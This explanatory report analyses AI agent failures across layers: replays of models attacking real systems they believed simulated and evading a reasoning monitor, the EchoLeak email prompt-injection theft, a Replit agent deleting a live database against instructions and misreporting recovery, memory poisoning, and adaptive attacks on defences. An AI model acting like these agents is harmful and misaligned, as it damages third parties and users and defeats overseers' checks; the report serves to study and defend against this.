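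In October, AISI (2026) published its own replay. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model was using. They inserted up to 16 statements or clues that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would cause harm and was outside the test's scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

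Anthropic had more success by adding one plain line to the latest result, saying that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The position of the information may explain part of the difference. In Anthropic's tests, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the model's context, but only 40% of the time when three more turns followed. AISI put its edits in a summary, and the model then continued for up to 50 turns.

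This also casts doubt on a remedy Anthropic suggested in July, a prompt that clearly states which systems are off limits. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so the model would have read that prompt long before it did any damage. A limit stated at the start might still work better than a reminder partway through, because the model would not yet have committed to a plan.

A serious objection to all these replays is that they were simulations, so a model that suspected a simulation was right, and its behaviour may not show what it would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. But Mythos 5 attacked under the same conditions in which it said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. Five other models also often attacked in such conditions.

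The mismatch explanation fits the other two Claude models in Anthropic's main incidents better. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the test covered it, because the test machines could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. The research model stopped in 5.5% of replays from the point where it had originally recognised a real company. It never stopped when the researchers made the company look fictional, and always stopped when they added a statement to its reasoning that the target was real. That statement may have worked partly as an instruction, however, so the last result doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

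Anthropic's staff believed that the network was closed when it was open, so the test's design still did not match the network. But Mythos 5 also had a fault, and the open network let that fault affect other people. Correcting the prompt would probably have left much of the danger in place.

The fault in the model could also have made a control in another layer fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning after a run for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Two safeguards give less protection than they seem to if one relies on the other's account of events. Monitors that could block actions during a run did catch the behaviour reliably.

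### Two cases from 2025

EchoLeak was a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with private documents, follow the instructions, and put private information into a web address that the employee's browser would load automatically. Microsoft fixed the problem and said it had not affected any customers.

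EchoLeak worked mainly by combining three ordinary features. Companies want the assistant to read emails from outsiders, the assistant needs private documents to be useful, and browsers routinely load images automatically. But the attack also had to get past filters meant to catch hidden instructions and outside links, and specialists could have found the faults in those filters by testing each one. A review of each layer might therefore have made the attack harder without revealing the whole route. Blocking the data's way out would have prevented the theft even if the model obeyed the email. Microsoft published few details of its fix, so outsiders cannot tell which condition it removed.

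The second case involved no attacker. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. By his account, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. He later restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate testing databases from live ones.

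Lemkin's instruction was text in the context window, and nothing in the infrastructure enforced it. The failure was a mismatch if he reasonably expected the instruction to be enforced, and a propagation if the agent's disobedience counts as the original fault. Either way, a reviewer of the infrastructure layer could have found the excess privilege, because software teams have long kept test and live databases separate. That separation would have protected the live records from this agent whatever it did.

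The record doesn't establish why the agent deleted the data. The agent gave an explanation when Lemkin asked, but Anthropic's later work gives a reason to distrust such explanations. When questioned, Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers about what it believed, and it admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as private.

### The same three questions

| Case | Kind of failure | Would a review of each layer alone have found it? | Would removing one condition have prevented it? |
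|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mismatch, made worse by a fault in at least one model | Yes, by testing the network | Yes: internet access |
| OpenAI | Conjunction, then propagation | Partly | Unclear: the first repairs failed |
| AISI | Conjunction | Probably not, under the rules of the time | Probably: internet access |
| EchoLeak | Conjunction, with weak filters | Partly | Probably: the route out |
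| Replit | Mismatch or propagation | Yes, by checking database access | Yes: access to live data |

In the four cases where the last column gives a likely answer, the condition to remove was something the agent or its output could reach, and none depended on making the model behave better. This supports strict limits on authority, which an engineer can often set within one layer. OpenAI's case shows that a single limit is weak protection when the agent is good at finding ways around it.

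Removing one link would break almost any chain of events, and it is much easier to pick the link after the event, so the last column doesn't show that these failures were easy to foresee. The middle column has a similar problem, because it describes reviewers who ask the right question. AISI's testers knew that the internet connection was open, and OpenAI's responders knew about the message board, but neither group knew how the models would use them.

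## How many recorded failures involve more than one layer?

Nobody knows how many recorded failures needed conditions in two layers at once. The closest thing to a count is a study published in August 2026, in which researchers found more than one layer involved in 82% of 62 incidents. But that figure depends on the rule for coding incidents and on labels that two language models seldom agreed on. Larger collections of incidents also suggest that failures often have several contributing causes. However, public reports seldom describe what an agent had permission to do, so readers can rarely tell whether its permissions were one of those causes.

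### Two percentages from one study

Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 failures of AI agents from public sources, mainly the AI Incident Database and reports by companies and security researchers. They assigned each failure one primary layer from their CASE framework and listed any other layers that contributed.

| CASE layer | Primary layer | Contributed at all |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
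| Group of agents | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| Team of people and agents | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| Automated fleet | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

More than one layer contributed to 51 of the 62 incidents (82%), and the average incident involved 2.61 layers. Yet the single agent was the primary layer in 84% of incidents. Telukunta and colleagues had predicted that a substantial share would belong primarily to groups of agents or to human supervision, but they report that this prediction failed, as only 15% did.

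Both percentages can be so high because of the coding rule. The primary layer is the first one that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly, and the single agent comes first in the order. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that this rule pushes primary codes towards the single agent.

Suppose a forged email leads the invoice agent to request a payment of £25,000 to the forger. The clerk compares the account number with the poisoned memory and approves the payment. Nobody has set up an alert for first payments to new accounts. A better-designed agent would have refused to pay an account that nobody had confirmed.

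| Coding rule | Layers recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record the first layer that could have interrupted the failure | Single agent | One layer |
| Record every layer that contributed | Single agent; team of people and agents; automated fleet | Three layers |

A researcher who coded a hundred thefts like this one would place all of them in the single-agent layer under the first rule and count all of them as multi-layer failures under the second. Under a rule that assigns each failure to the last safeguard that failed, the researcher might attribute every failure to the clerk.

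If anything, the 84% figure supports checking layers one at a time, because by the study's definition a correctly designed single agent would have prevented those failures. That standard is demanding, since the CASE framework lists nine kinds of control for a single agent, including narrow permissions and an automatic shutdown. Telukunta and colleagues argue that firms still need controls in the other layers, because most of the same incidents also involved weak supervision or operations. A second safeguard is useful when the first one fails, but a weak second safeguard doesn't show that a good check of the first would have missed the problem.

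### Scales of agency

The CASE layers are scales of agency, whereas the invoice agent's five layers are a technical stack. The agent's supplier memory and payment credential both belong to the single agent, so the combination behind the original £8,400 theft would fall within one CASE layer. The theft could still count towards the 82%, but only because of another factor, such as the missing alert. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how often failures cross the boundaries between model, data, framework and infrastructure.

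Some of the CASE categories are also broad. The fleet layer includes any absence of monitoring, which a coder could find in almost any failure that nobody stopped in time. This may be partly why 43 of the 52 incidents with the single agent as their primary layer also had a fleet code.

### How far the coders agreed

Language models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.8 read 363 candidate reports twice, with differently worded instructions, and GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another company, read them once. The models extracted features of each failure, and a program used fixed rules to map those features to layers.

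To measure agreement, Telukunta and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The models from different companies agreed on 331 of the 363 reports, or 91%. Most of the reports did not qualify for the study, so two coders who each rejected most of them would often agree by chance. The published kappa of 0.643 implies a chance agreement of about 75%, so the models achieved about 16 of the 25 percentage points of possible improvement over chance, or 64%. The two readings by Claude had a higher kappa, 0.83, but comparing them mainly tests whether the wording of the instructions matters.

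Most disagreements between the two companies' models were about whether a report described an autonomous agent. The study's first author settled every disagreement, which increased the collection from 50 incidents to 62. About a fifth of the final sample therefore depends on one person's decisions about what to include, although that person recorded a reason for each.

Kappa measures agreement on the primary layer only, but the 82% depends on the secondary layers. The models' average overlap on secondary layers was 0.173 in the study, where overlap is the number of layers both models named divided by the number that either named. If one model named the human team and the fleet, and the other named only the fleet, the overlap would be 0.5.

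Low overlap casts doubt on any claim about which layers fail together, but the 82% could still be right. If one model named only the human team and the other only the fleet, their overlap would be zero, but both would have found a second layer. If instead one model often named no secondary layer, the 82% is doubtful too. The study's 95% confidence interval of 71% to 90% accounts for sampling error but not coding mistakes. Telukunta and colleagues offer the results as evidence about the structure of failures, not as precise measurements.

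### Present together or needed together

Even if every report is coded correctly, two layers can contribute to the same reported failure without interacting. To show that they interacted, an investigator has to establish that removing either layer's contribution would have prevented the harm.

The £8,400 theft passes this test. The invoice agent would have paid the supplier if its memory had held the right account number, and a payment tool that refused unconfirmed accounts would have blocked the fraudulent payment. If the investigator also found outdated software on the cloud server, which the forger never touched, it wouldn't belong in the explanation, because updating it would not have prevented the theft. A coder who recorded every weakness in the report would add the infrastructure layer anyway.

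It makes sense to apply the test only to changes that would leave the agent able to do its job. Removing the mailbox tool would also have prevented the theft, but then the agent could not have read any invoices. The test can also miss causes that duplicate each other. If the forger had planted the number in two places and the agent would have used either, correcting only one would not have prevented the theft. The investigator would have to correct both at once to see the effect.

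The test doesn't distinguish conjunction from propagation, because a theft that began with a break-in on the server would also pass it. The investigator must also establish whether each condition passed its own layer's check.

Researchers can apply the test in a laboratory by running an agent many times and comparing how often harm occurs with and without each condition. The HarnessSafe experiments did this for the links of an attack. Someone studying a public incident usually has only a report, which may not describe the conditions that matter.

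### What public reports leave out

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. It labels each event with one or more of OWASP's ten categories of agent risk, unless the event is outside the list's scope. Of the 451 events within scope, 350 (78%) have more than one label.

This does not confirm the 82%, because the labels describe mechanisms rather than layers, and the mechanisms overlap. A hostile email that makes an agent misuse a tool could count as both goal hijacking and tool misuse. Automatic rules assigned all the labels for 175 of the events. A second person reviewed the whole catalogue but could see the existing labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement.

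A researcher could search the registry for events labeled with both memory poisoning and privilege abuse. They would have more trouble learning whether narrower permissions would have prevented the harm, because the registry lists the agent's access to tools as unknown for all 487 events, and for 390 of them the sources don't establish whether any safeguard worked.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, which used 695 incidents from two public databases. They sorted the agents into only two levels of autonomy because reports rarely gave consistent details about approval requirements or the scope of an agent's actions. A few incidents are better documented. In one, an Amazon coding agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13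 hours. Narrower access would probably have prevented the outage, but enforcing the approval rule would have prevented it only if the reviewers had noticed the danger.

The registry is more informative about failures without an attacker. It records 92 of these, of which 87 caused real harm, though some involve robots and other systems that don't use generative AI. Of the 81 events in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody was harmed, 34 (42%) had no attacker. These cases are a natural place to look for conjunctions, although ordinary model mistakes could also explain many of them.

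A test made up entirely of attacks cannot reproduce such failures. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in the InjecAgent benchmark start with hostile instructions in a tool's output. The cases cover three of the registry's twelve "surfaces", the parts of AI systems where failures occur: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. They do not cover memory stores or groups of agents. InjecAgent's designers built it to test hidden instructions, so its limited scope is not a flaw. Other benchmarks may cover more surfaces.

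The registry's percentages depend on what people choose to publish, so they are not rates of failure among agents in use. For example, 199 of the 487 events are weaknesses that somebody reported responsibly, and only two of those caused real harm. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

### Faults at the boundaries between components

Software fault reports often contain better evidence about causes, because developers usually have to work out what went wrong to repair a fault. Shah, Morovati and colleagues gathered 13,602 fault reports and repairs from 40 open-source agent projects and analysed a sample of 385 by hand (*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, 2026).

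The most common root cause, with 101 faults, was mismatched data formats. For example, a language model might produce loosely structured text when the receiving program needs a fixed list of fields. Another 79 faults arose when an outside software library changed or became incompatible. Unstable interfaces to AI models caused 42, and other unstable outside services caused 12. These four categories make up 234 of the 361 root causes in the published totals, or about 65%.

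In most of these faults, the developers of one component had made a false or outdated assumption about another. This supports the idea that such mismatches are common, at least among faults that developers manage to repair. But many of them would fall within a single layer. An agent's program and the library it uses both belong to the framework layer, as do the invoice agent's mailbox and payment tools in the example where yen were confused with pounds.

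Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms and root causes that often occurred together.

| Symptom | Associated root cause | Share of faults with the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Software fails to install | Changed or incompatible library | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Software fails to build | Changed or incompatible library | 18 of 32 (56%) |
| Agent behaves strangely | Inconsistent record of the task's progress | 12 of 24 (50%) |
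| Model call fails | Unstable interface to the model | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Program stops with an unhandled error | Earlier error passed on badly | 19 of 45 (42%) |

These associations come from a sample and don't establish causes, but they suggest that some symptoms are better clues than others. Failed installations were nearly always linked to a library, while strange behaviour was linked to its most common cause only half the time. An investigator who assumed that a strangely behaving agent had a faulty model could easily look in the wrong place.

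Shah and colleagues gave each fault one type, one symptom and one root cause, so their data can't show how many faults needed two causes at once. When they asked 145 developers to review the list of fault types, most thought it covered the faults they had seen. Several said it lacked failures of coordination between agents, such as a valid message from one agent that changes another's goal.

### Blaming the model for a poisoned memory

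Investigators can hide a cross-layer failure by blaming it on one layer, even if their layered model has a heading for combinations. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that is easy to blame on the model. They built a system of three agents that share a memory and write reports, then put a false document in the memory. The document looked like company policy and led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that privacy rules prohibit.

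The researchers ran the system with and without each document. Adding the document raised the share of agents that disclosed an identifier by 51 to 69 percentage points on average, depending on the model. These averages cover only the 65 of 70 documents that met the study's criteria, which included having some effect. The researchers tested only fairly small open models, so larger ones might behave differently.

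Ahad and colleagues then ran an automated tool called Who&When on 64 of the failures. One of its methods wrongly attributed all 64 to the model, although the tool is right about 53.5% of the time on ordinary failures. If it had the same accuracy here and each answer were independent, the chance of 64 wrong answers in a row would be 0.465^64, or about 5 in 10^22.

This comparison is less striking than it looks, because Who&When is designed to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. It may have had no way to attribute a failure to a document in memory. The result shows what can happen when an organisation relies on a tool that looks for causes in only one layer, but not that human investigators would make the same mistake.

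Ahad and colleagues also argue that nobody can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model by auditing the model alone, because both can produce identical session logs. That is true if the logs leave out what the agents retrieved. But the agents cited 59 of the 65 documents as justification in their written reasoning. An investigator who read that reasoning could find those documents and ask who uploaded them.

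A wrong diagnosis can lead to an expensive repair that doesn't last. Ahad and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that retrains its model after a privacy breach. The breach stops, then returns in the next reporting cycle because the false document is still in memory. Chen and colleagues argue that when researchers test agents that learn from experience, a score for blocking an attack doesn't show whether anyone has repaired its cause. Researchers also need to track the stored content afterwards to see whether it causes harm again.

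Counterfactual composition testing, a method from Ahad and colleagues, did much better than Who&When. It compares what the agents do with and without a memory entry, and it identified the responsible entry 87.5% of the time with no false alarms. This is half of the test for interaction, because the researchers varied the entry but not the agents' access to customer identifiers. Agents that could not read those identifiers could not have put them in a report. An investigator who blamed only the memory could therefore leave an unnecessary permission in place.

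### How well automated investigators find the cause

Long tasks make failures harder to diagnose correctly. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. The record can also be too long for people to read in full. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, investigators analysed more than 70,000 agent messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had previously missed.

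That last detail comes from *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well language models can do this work. The paper defined the root cause as the first point where a run departed from a correct one. After the models gave a diagnosis, the researchers prompted them three more times to challenge it and search for evidence they had not read.

| Test | Measure | GPT-5.5, before and after | Claude Opus 4.8, before and after |
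|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix, 50 very long runs | F1 score | 0.36 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.61 |
| TRAIL, 148 long runs | Right place and type of error | 14% → 21% | 13% → 15% |
| TELBench, 33 research tasks | Right place | 18% → 24% | 9% → 15% |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's named causes that are right with the share of the right causes that it names, and a perfect score is 1. Scores are higher on MegaRCA-Mix than on the other tests partly because a model has to choose the right category of failure, whereas the other tests require it to find the exact place in the record. A firm could use such a model to suggest where to look, but it would be unwise to close a case on the model's answer alone. Newer models may do better, though using a more capable model was not enough by itself. On TRAIL, Claude Fable 5 did about as well as the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 when both used the extra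 searches.

Raj and colleagues found that the extra searches did not help on short records, where a model had already read most of the evidence. Prompting it further in these cases often led it to abandon a correct answer. A firm that uses such a tool should therefore ask it to search for more evidence only when some remains unread.

Even a more accurate tool of this kind would poorly describe failures with several joint causes, because the tests reward identifying a single root cause. For the £8,400 theft, a tool that read the records of both sessions could correctly identify the memory update as the first error but omit the agent's authority to pay any account. The firm might then clean the memory but leave the agent able to pay another forger.

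*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes a more flexible record, in which a reviewer can name a primary cause and several contributing ones. If a travel-booking agent makes an unsuitable choice, the reviewer can record whether it exceeded its budget or had never been told about an accessibility rule. When two systems give conflicting accounts of what happened, the reviewer can leave the case contested instead of choosing one category. For the invoice agent, the reviewer could list both the memory and the payment authority as causes, but would still need to test whether removing each one would have prevented the theft.

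## Why keep layers, and which checks make up for what they miss?

A failure with causes in two layers can sometimes be repaired in just one. The firm can stop the forged-email theft by changing how its supplier memory accepts bank details or which accounts its payment tool will pay. A specialist in the relevant layer can make either change, which is a strong practical reason to keep layers. But somebody first has to notice how the two causes combine and take responsibility for the repair, and in a layered model that is nobody's job. Combination rules, data tracking, tests of the whole agent and joined records can all help, though each could miss the theft if the firm set it up carelessly.

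### Do an agent's parts interact weakly?

The theoretical case for layers goes back to Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon imagined a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room evens out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to disappear. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run only its average temperature matters to the rest of the building, so one thermometer per room is enough.

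A layered review works on the same principle, with one report per layer instead of one thermometer per room. It can also save a lot of searching. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Opening it by blind trial would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500. A check within one layer is like a click, because it lets an engineer find a fault there without testing every arrangement of the other layers. These checks miss a conjunction, because every condition in it passes its own check.

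Simon called near-decomposability "a rather strong property" but thought it was common in nature. It may be less common in software. In a study of cloud systems, which consist of many cooperating services, Gupta, Xu and their co-authors observe that many recent production incidents showed up through interactions between systems.

Agents fit Simon's description in some respects. For example, moving the invoice agent to another server should rarely change how it reads a bill. But the context window connects the model to nearly everything else. Simon made a similar exception for the economy, where most industries deal mainly with a few others but consumers buy from most of them.

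A single detail can also pass between an agent's layers unchanged. Heat from a hot cubicle spreads out and barely warms the next room, but one false account number in a memory of 1,000 suppliers reaches the payment tool intact, and the memory's average accuracy would not reveal the error. Attackers look for such details, so agents are probably closer to nearly decomposable under ordinary faults than under attack.

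Simon also saw that a hierarchical description can mislead. An outline has no place for a relation between a detail of one part and a detail of another, so people who work from the outline tend to lose it. He left open whether the world is mostly hierarchical or whether we fail to notice the parts that aren't. Similarly, a firm that files its incidents by layer and finds few that cross layers can't be sure whether such incidents are rare or whether filing by layer hides them.

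### Crossing layers has its own dangers

In the early 2000s, designers of wireless networks proposed many schemes in which one layer adapts to conditions in another. Kawadia and Kumar (2005) warned in *A Cautionary Perspective on Cross Layer Design* that these schemes could backfire. Layers let teams work in parallel and replace one part without redesigning the rest. The designer of a scheme that crosses layers has to consider its effect on the whole system.

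Kawadia and Kumar simulated radios that send faster when the signal is good. But the layer that chose routes preferred the fewest hops, so it picked the longest ones, where the signal was weakest and the radios sent slowest. Along a line of 18 radios, the adaptive scheme delivered 226 kilobits a second, while a plain scheme that sent only at top speed, over short distances, delivered 455. Kawadia and Kumar picked their scenarios to produce such problems, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problems are.

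However, the experiment also complicates the case for layers, because the speed adjustment and the routing rule each made sense alone and the loss appeared only when both ran together. It supports testing layers together as strongly as it supports caution about adding connections between them.

For agents, the warning applies most to safeguards that adjust themselves. Suppose the firm lets the invoice agent's approval limit rise from £20,000 to £30,000 whenever the clerk has more than 50 payments waiting. A forger could send many small bills, wait for the limit to rise and then submit one for £28,000. A check that reads records from several layers and can only stop a payment is less risky, though it may still delay payments to honest suppliers.

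Kawadia and Kumar want designers to draw a graph of which quantities depend on which, and check it for loops, before adding a link between layers. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, also want engineers to map dependencies between layers. But they worry about the opposite mistake, making boundaries so rigid that they hide those dependencies. Both concerns are reasonable. Teams can keep their boundaries and still write down what crosses them, for example in assume-guarantee contracts.

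### One repair, several possible owners

Layers also help designers find missing controls. In Chu's grid of seven layers and four time classes, seven of the 28 cells have no published defence, and researchers have documented attacks in three of those. Companies may have unpublished defences there, but a firm can still use an empty cell to decide which specialist to ask.

If a harm requires both A and B, the designer can prevent it by removing either one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding private mail. The developer could prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keeping private mail away from it, or having a person approve its outgoing messages.

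Companies already repair their products this way. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had found ways to steal data from. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. An attacker could presumably still fool the models but no longer get the data out.

Some single repairs stop more attacks than others. If the supplier memory stops accepting bank details from emails, an intruder on the cloud server can still change a number there. If the payment tool refuses unconfirmed accounts, both attacks fail, as long as the intruder can't mark an account as confirmed.

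When several people could make the repair, each may leave it to the others. Suppose three managers each control one condition and don't discuss the repair. Making it would cost a manager's own department £1,000 in staff time, while an open gap would cost every department £4,000. A manager saves money on average by acting only if there is more than a 1 in 4 chance that both of the others do nothing. If each does nothing half the time, that chance is exactly 1 in 4, so no manager gains by behaving differently. All three then do nothing 12.5% of the time, and the gap stays open.

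By the same reasoning, five managers would leave the problem unfixed about 18% of the time, so adding people who could fix it makes it more likely that nobody does. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Managers can avoid it by talking to each other, and the firm can prevent it by naming one owner for each dangerous combination it knows about.

The owner should also record why the control exists, because it can look pointless from inside its own layer. A new payments engineer might stop the payment tool from refusing unconfirmed accounts because the clerk phones every supplier, while a new clerk might stop phoning because the tool refuses those accounts. If both happened, each would be relying on a safeguard that no longer existed.

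People who assemble their own agents can't rely on anyone else to check for failures between layers. Willison points out that vendors can't protect users who combine tools from different sources, because no vendor controls the combination.

### The arithmetic of defence in depth

A careful firm might remove two or three conditions in case one repair fails. This is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses. If three checks each miss 10% of forged emails and their misses are independent, 0.1% of forged emails get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

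Now suppose half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a false number in a supplier memory that all three checks consult. In 5% of cases the shared cause is present and every check fails. In the other 95%, each check misses 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, independently of the others. The share that gets past all three is:

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501.

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if half of each check's misses share a cause |
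|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Out of 1,000 forged emails, about 50 get through all three checks, rather than the one that would if the checks failed independently. A fourth or fifth check of the same kind hardly helps. A phone call to the supplier doesn't depend on the memory the checks share, so even if the clerk misses one forgery in ten, adding the call would cut the share that gets through from 5% to 0.5%. A firm with money for one more safeguard should therefore look at what its present safeguards have in common before it considers how accurate the new one is.

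Darapaneni and colleagues work through a similar calculation for an insurer's assistant, using invented detection rates. The model's training lets through 40% of the attacks that a user types in, and filters on its input and output reduce this to 6%. The same three safeguards let through 42% of attacks hidden as instructions in a retrieved document, largely because the document never passes through the input filter. Having a separate model with no permissions read outside documents reduces that to 4.2%.

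In their calculation, the filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a firm that handles 10,000 invoices a year would wrongly stop about 490 of them, or roughly two every working day.

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that the real safeguards would not be independent. Two filters built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same text, and filters that both process Telugu poorly will miss the same Telugu attack.

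A persistent attacker can make matters worse by searching for whatever gets through. According to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks that could adapt over many attempts. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority. These figures are for individual defences, so they don't show how well a stack of them would work. But multiplying published miss rates will probably give far too low an estimate of the stack's miss rate.

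### Rules about combined abilities

The easiest way to guard against failures between layers is to ban certain combinations of abilities. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its user's data to anyone who can place an instruction in the content it reads. The trifecta applies only to data theft, though, not to the forger's attempt to get money.

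Meta's Rule of Two is broader. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, draws on the firm's bank account and makes payments. Someone applying the rule would ask for supervision of every payment, including those under £20,000. The firm could instead restrict the third property by letting the agent pay only confirmed accounts, as Meta would restrict its email assistant to trusted recipients. A reviewer could find this fix in a few minutes without having imagined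 the forged email.

But the rule applies to each session separately, and the theft spans two. As with David C's rule about privileges, the firm could comply by having one agent read emails without access to private data and another make payments. The false number would still reach the bank through the supplier memory. The rule covers this case only if the firm treats its own memory as an untrustworthy input.

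In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) found a very similar problem in a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. Each agent followed the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole broke it. Alhindi ran each agent and tool in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system core with mathematical proofs of its main security properties. The designer fixes every permitted connection before the system starts, so a program can work out in advance what the whole team could do.

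On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, these restrictions cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The restrictions also make the system less flexible, since nobody can add a tool while it is running. Alhindi also notes that the agent responsible for approvals can still approve a false invoice. Permissions control which functions an agent may call, but they don't check whether a particular call is right.

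Software can apply combination rules very quickly. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a program that classified all 28 pairs of eight abilities in a customer-service policy and identified six prohibited pairs. Each check during a run took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The program also detected a conflict between two of the policy's rules that made it impossible for an agent to delete a customer.

Checking abilities in pairs can miss a harm that needs three. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) deals with the trifecta by automatically removing one of the three abilities, external communication, from any set of permissions that would otherwise include them all, so nobody has to volunteer to give it up.

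All such rules cover only what their writers thought to list. SkillReact's version of the trifecta leaves out exposure to untrusted content, which Wang and colleagues treat as part of how an attack arrives rather than as an ability of a skill. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules on whether one tool may follow another, but only within a single run. The firm could use such a rule to forbid any payment that follows a change of bank details in the same run, but this would not stop the £8,400 payment to the forger 24 days later.

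### Tracking data from source to action

Data-flow tracking addresses the gap between sessions. The system labels each piece of data with its source, keeps the label attached when the agent copies or summarises the data, and checks the labels before any sensitive action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". The false account number, for example, looks harmless and does damage only because it determines where money goes.

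Some systems of this kind stop outside data from changing the agent's plan. That alone would not protect the firm, because the forger changes only the account number. The plan is still to pay the right supplier the right amount. The firm also needs a rule about which data may fill in the account number.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a tracker for agents' memories. Each entry has a signature from whoever wrote it and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. If an entry descends from an untrusted source, the agent can still read it, but a gate blocks any sensitive action that relies on it. The labels persist across sessions, so the false number from 3 March would still have its label on 27 March.

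Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage with a system that only verified who wrote each entry. In a simulation of three kinds of memory attack, MemLineage stopped all three and the simpler system stopped one. The simpler system missed, for example, poisoned summaries that the agent had written itself, because their signatures were genuine. On six AgentDojo banking tests set up to make the agent vulnerable, attacks succeeded in all six without the tracker and in none with it. These tests show the mechanism working, but six are too few to estimate a rate.

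The tracker estimates how strongly one entry influenced another, and its estimate weakens with each retelling. In one simulation, link strength starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each further step, so the fifth link has a strength of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 catches a direct copy but misses the fifth link. Ouyang and Hou therefore recommend 0.10 or less for chains of that length. A lower threshold is likely to mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

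A gate that refused every payment whose details depend on outside data would make the invoice agent useless, since the amounts have to come from suppliers' emails. MemLineage can instead check each of a tool's inputs separately, but someone at the firm still has to write the rules.

Even with good rules, the clerk would still have to phone suppliers who change banks, because honest and forged changes carry the same label.

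How much tracking slows an agent depends on the method. MemLineage adds less than a millisecond to most operations, although one of its ways of judging influence uses a second language model, which would take much longer. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many existing trackers slow agents down substantially, and calls for principled ways to relax a label once it is safe.

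The lists of sources and destinations matter here too. The catalogue in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes tools that recall memories as sources to track and tools that send email as destinations to watch. The firm would have to make sure its payment tool was on such a list.

Engineers can do some tracking by reading the agent's code before it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance post on the TITO scanner describes a test in which TITO traced 169 data flows in a sample agent with five tools in about three seconds. It reported four medium-severity problems, each a place where data passed between components without a check. A busy team might have postponed fixing any one of them, but together they meant that nothing between the user and the database checked the data.

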